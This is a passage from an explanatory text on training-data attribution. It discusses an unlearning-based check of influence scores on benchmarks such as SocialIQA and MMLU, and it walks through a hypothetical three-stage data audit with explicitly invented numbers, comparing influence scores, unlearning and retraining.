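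For that check, Matlin and colleagues made the base model forget the 200 highest-scoring documents in each topic and compared the damage with the effect of forgetting random documents on the same topic. They used NGDiff, which combines gradient descent on the retain set with gradient ascent on the forget set after scaling both gradients to the same length. They trained only a small set of added weights. The 24 topics and three seeds gave 72 pairs of runs per benchmark. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost after forgetting the high-scoring documents than after forgetting the random ones.

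| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Median extra loss (points) | 95% interval | Adjusted p-value, 72 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 | 0.00001 |
| MMLU STEM | 59.7% | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 | 0.028 |
| MMLU social sciences | 75.2% | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 | 0.227 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4% | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 | above 0.99 |

Only SocialIQA shows a clear effect, and the evidence for it is weaker than its p-value suggests, because the 72 pairs are 24 topics repeated three times and so are not independent. A test on the 24 topic averages gives p-values of 0.022 for SocialIQA and 0.227 for MMLU STEM. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting the high-scoring documents did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones, but the difference is about three questions out of 1,172.

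The size of the control sets is unclear. The paper's first version reports that they were the same size as the targeted sets, but the later data page, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), lists 1,000 random documents and 200 targeted ones. If the controls were five times larger, the SocialIQA result would be more impressive, because unlearning 200 targeted documents did more damage than unlearning 1,000 random ones. But the other three results would be harder to interpret, because the larger controls could have hidden a real effect.

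The researchers also ran broader tests in which the model forgot 2,000 documents at a time. Forgetting random documents from the whole corpus did about as much damage as forgetting a typical topic, or more. The scores did not reliably identify which topics mattered. Industrial text scored highest for both MMLU benchmarks, but unlearning it did little harm to performance on either.

The researchers also measured how specific the damage was to the intended benchmark by dividing the damage to that benchmark by the average damage to the other three. Compared with forgetting the highest-scoring documents regardless of topic, using the best of three shortlisted topics made the damage 2.17 times as specific for SocialIQA and 1.45 times for MMLU STEM, but only 0.15 times for MMLU social sciences. However, they picked the best topic after trial runs. With the highest-scoring topic instead, the figures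 for SocialIQA and MMLU STEM fell to 1.33 and 0.25.

Matlin and colleagues call the validation partial because the effect was clear for only one benchmark. They caution that unlearning can show that a region of the training data matters as a whole, but not which documents matter or how. They studied a sample of documents and a single model, and they report that replications on two other models are in progress.

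Another reason for caution is that TrackStar's score is a refined version of GradDot, which also predicts the damage from a small ascent step. Forgetting high-scoring documents should therefore do extra damage even if retraining without them would not. This makes the failure on the other benchmarks more surprising than the success on SocialIQA.

Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026) presents the check as a test of what would happen if the researchers deleted the data, but nobody trained a model without the documents. Each run continued until the model assigned the forgotten documents probabilities as low as those the original model had assigned to scrambled copies. A model that had never trained on a document would normally still assign it a much higher probability than a scrambled copy, so this rule probably removes more than deleting the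 data would. The same is true of the random controls, which cancels some of the error. The 1.6 points are evidence that the scores identify documents relevant to SocialIQA, but they don't measure what those documents contributed.

The results also don't show that a developer should add more literature. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), which cites the study, argues that an unlearning test doesn't validate giving such data more weight in future training.

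The whole project took about 37,000 hours on high-end graphics processors (GPUs), including 20,000 to compute the documents' gradients, 8,000 to sort the documents and 6,000 for unlearning. Once the index existed, computing the gradients for the benchmark questions took only 20 hours. Indexing all 1.26 billion documents at the same rate as the original index would take over four million GPU-hours, so even a method that scores everything at once may have to work from a sample.

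### An audit in three stages

Suppose a language model took 1,000 GPU-hours to train on 500 sources of equal size. The score is the rise in test loss when a source is missing, in thousandths. An auditor could proceed as follows, with invented numbers throughout:

1. Compute influence scores for a sample of documents from every source and rank the sources.
2. Unlearn the 15 highest-ranked sources and five drawn at random from the other 485. For each, also unlearn two control sets of the same size, made of random documents on similar subjects from other sources, and subtract their average effect.
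3. Retrain without three of the 20 sources, using four seeds for each.

| Stage | Work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Influence scores | One index | 300 |
| Unlearning | 60 runs of 10 hours | 600 |
| Retraining | 12 retrained models and 3 more full models | 15,000 |
| Total | | 15,900 |

Retraining takes 94% of the compute, although it covers only three sources. Retraining without each of the 500 sources in turn, again with four seeds, would take about two million GPU-hours. Unlearning all 500 with controls would take 15,000 GPU-hours, so the 300 spent on influence scores save 14,400.

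The auditor retrains without the two highest-ranked sources, because their licences cost the most, and without a regional newspaper for which the first two stages gave conflicting results. The newspaper was one of the five sources drawn at random.

| Source | Influence score | Unlearning, minus controls | Retraining (margin of 3 either way) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical publisher | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| News agency | 8 | 10 | 1 |
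| Regional newspaper | 1 | 9 | 8 |

All three stages agree on the medical publisher. For the news agency, influence scores and unlearning agree with each other but not with retraining. Another agency supplied the same reports, as in the example that introduced the Shapley value. Influence scores and unlearning both start from the full model, and unlearning one agency's copy also damages what the model learned from the other's. The two methods can therefore share an error, so agreement between them is weak confirmation.

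The newspaper is the only source in its language, and summed influence scores underestimate the effect of groups that other sources can't replace. If unlearning had shown a large effect but retraining had shown none, the more likely explanation would have been that unlearning caused damage the controls didn't match.

Finding the newspaper among five sources drawn from the lower 485 should also make the auditor doubt the ranking. One miss in five is consistent with anywhere from two or three missed sources to nearly 350 in the lower 485. Before trusting the shortlist, the auditor should unlearn more low-ranked sources, at 30 GPU-hours each with controls.

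The opposite disagreement is harder to resolve. Suppose a legal archive has an influence score of 7, but unlearning it shows no effect. The auditor should first check how much the loss on the archive's text rose. If it hardly rose, the unlearning failed and the result is no evidence against the score. If it rose as much as on the control sets, the score becomes more doubtful, but only retraining can show whether it is wrong.

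Retraining takes much less compute when the suspect data was introduced late in training. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, studied a harmful behaviour that emerged in OLMo 2 during training on preferred and rejected answers. It ranked that data, removed the top 30,000 items or swapped their labels, and repeated only this last stage. It compared the results with a rerun on the unmodified data.

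| Situation | Tool |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of sources and no suspects | Influence scores on a sample, then unlearning a shortlist and some random sources |
| One strange output and no suspects | TRAK or TrackStar, or unlearning the output |
| A few large groups and many outputs to explain | Unlearning each group, checked against a few retrained models |
| Small removals, one score and a full record of a smooth training run | MAGIC |
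| Harmful text that a reader could recognise | A classifier, then unlearning or retraining to confirm the effect |
| Data added in the last stage of training | Retraining that stage |
| A handful of sources, or a payment that depends on the exact size of the effect | Retraining with several seeds |
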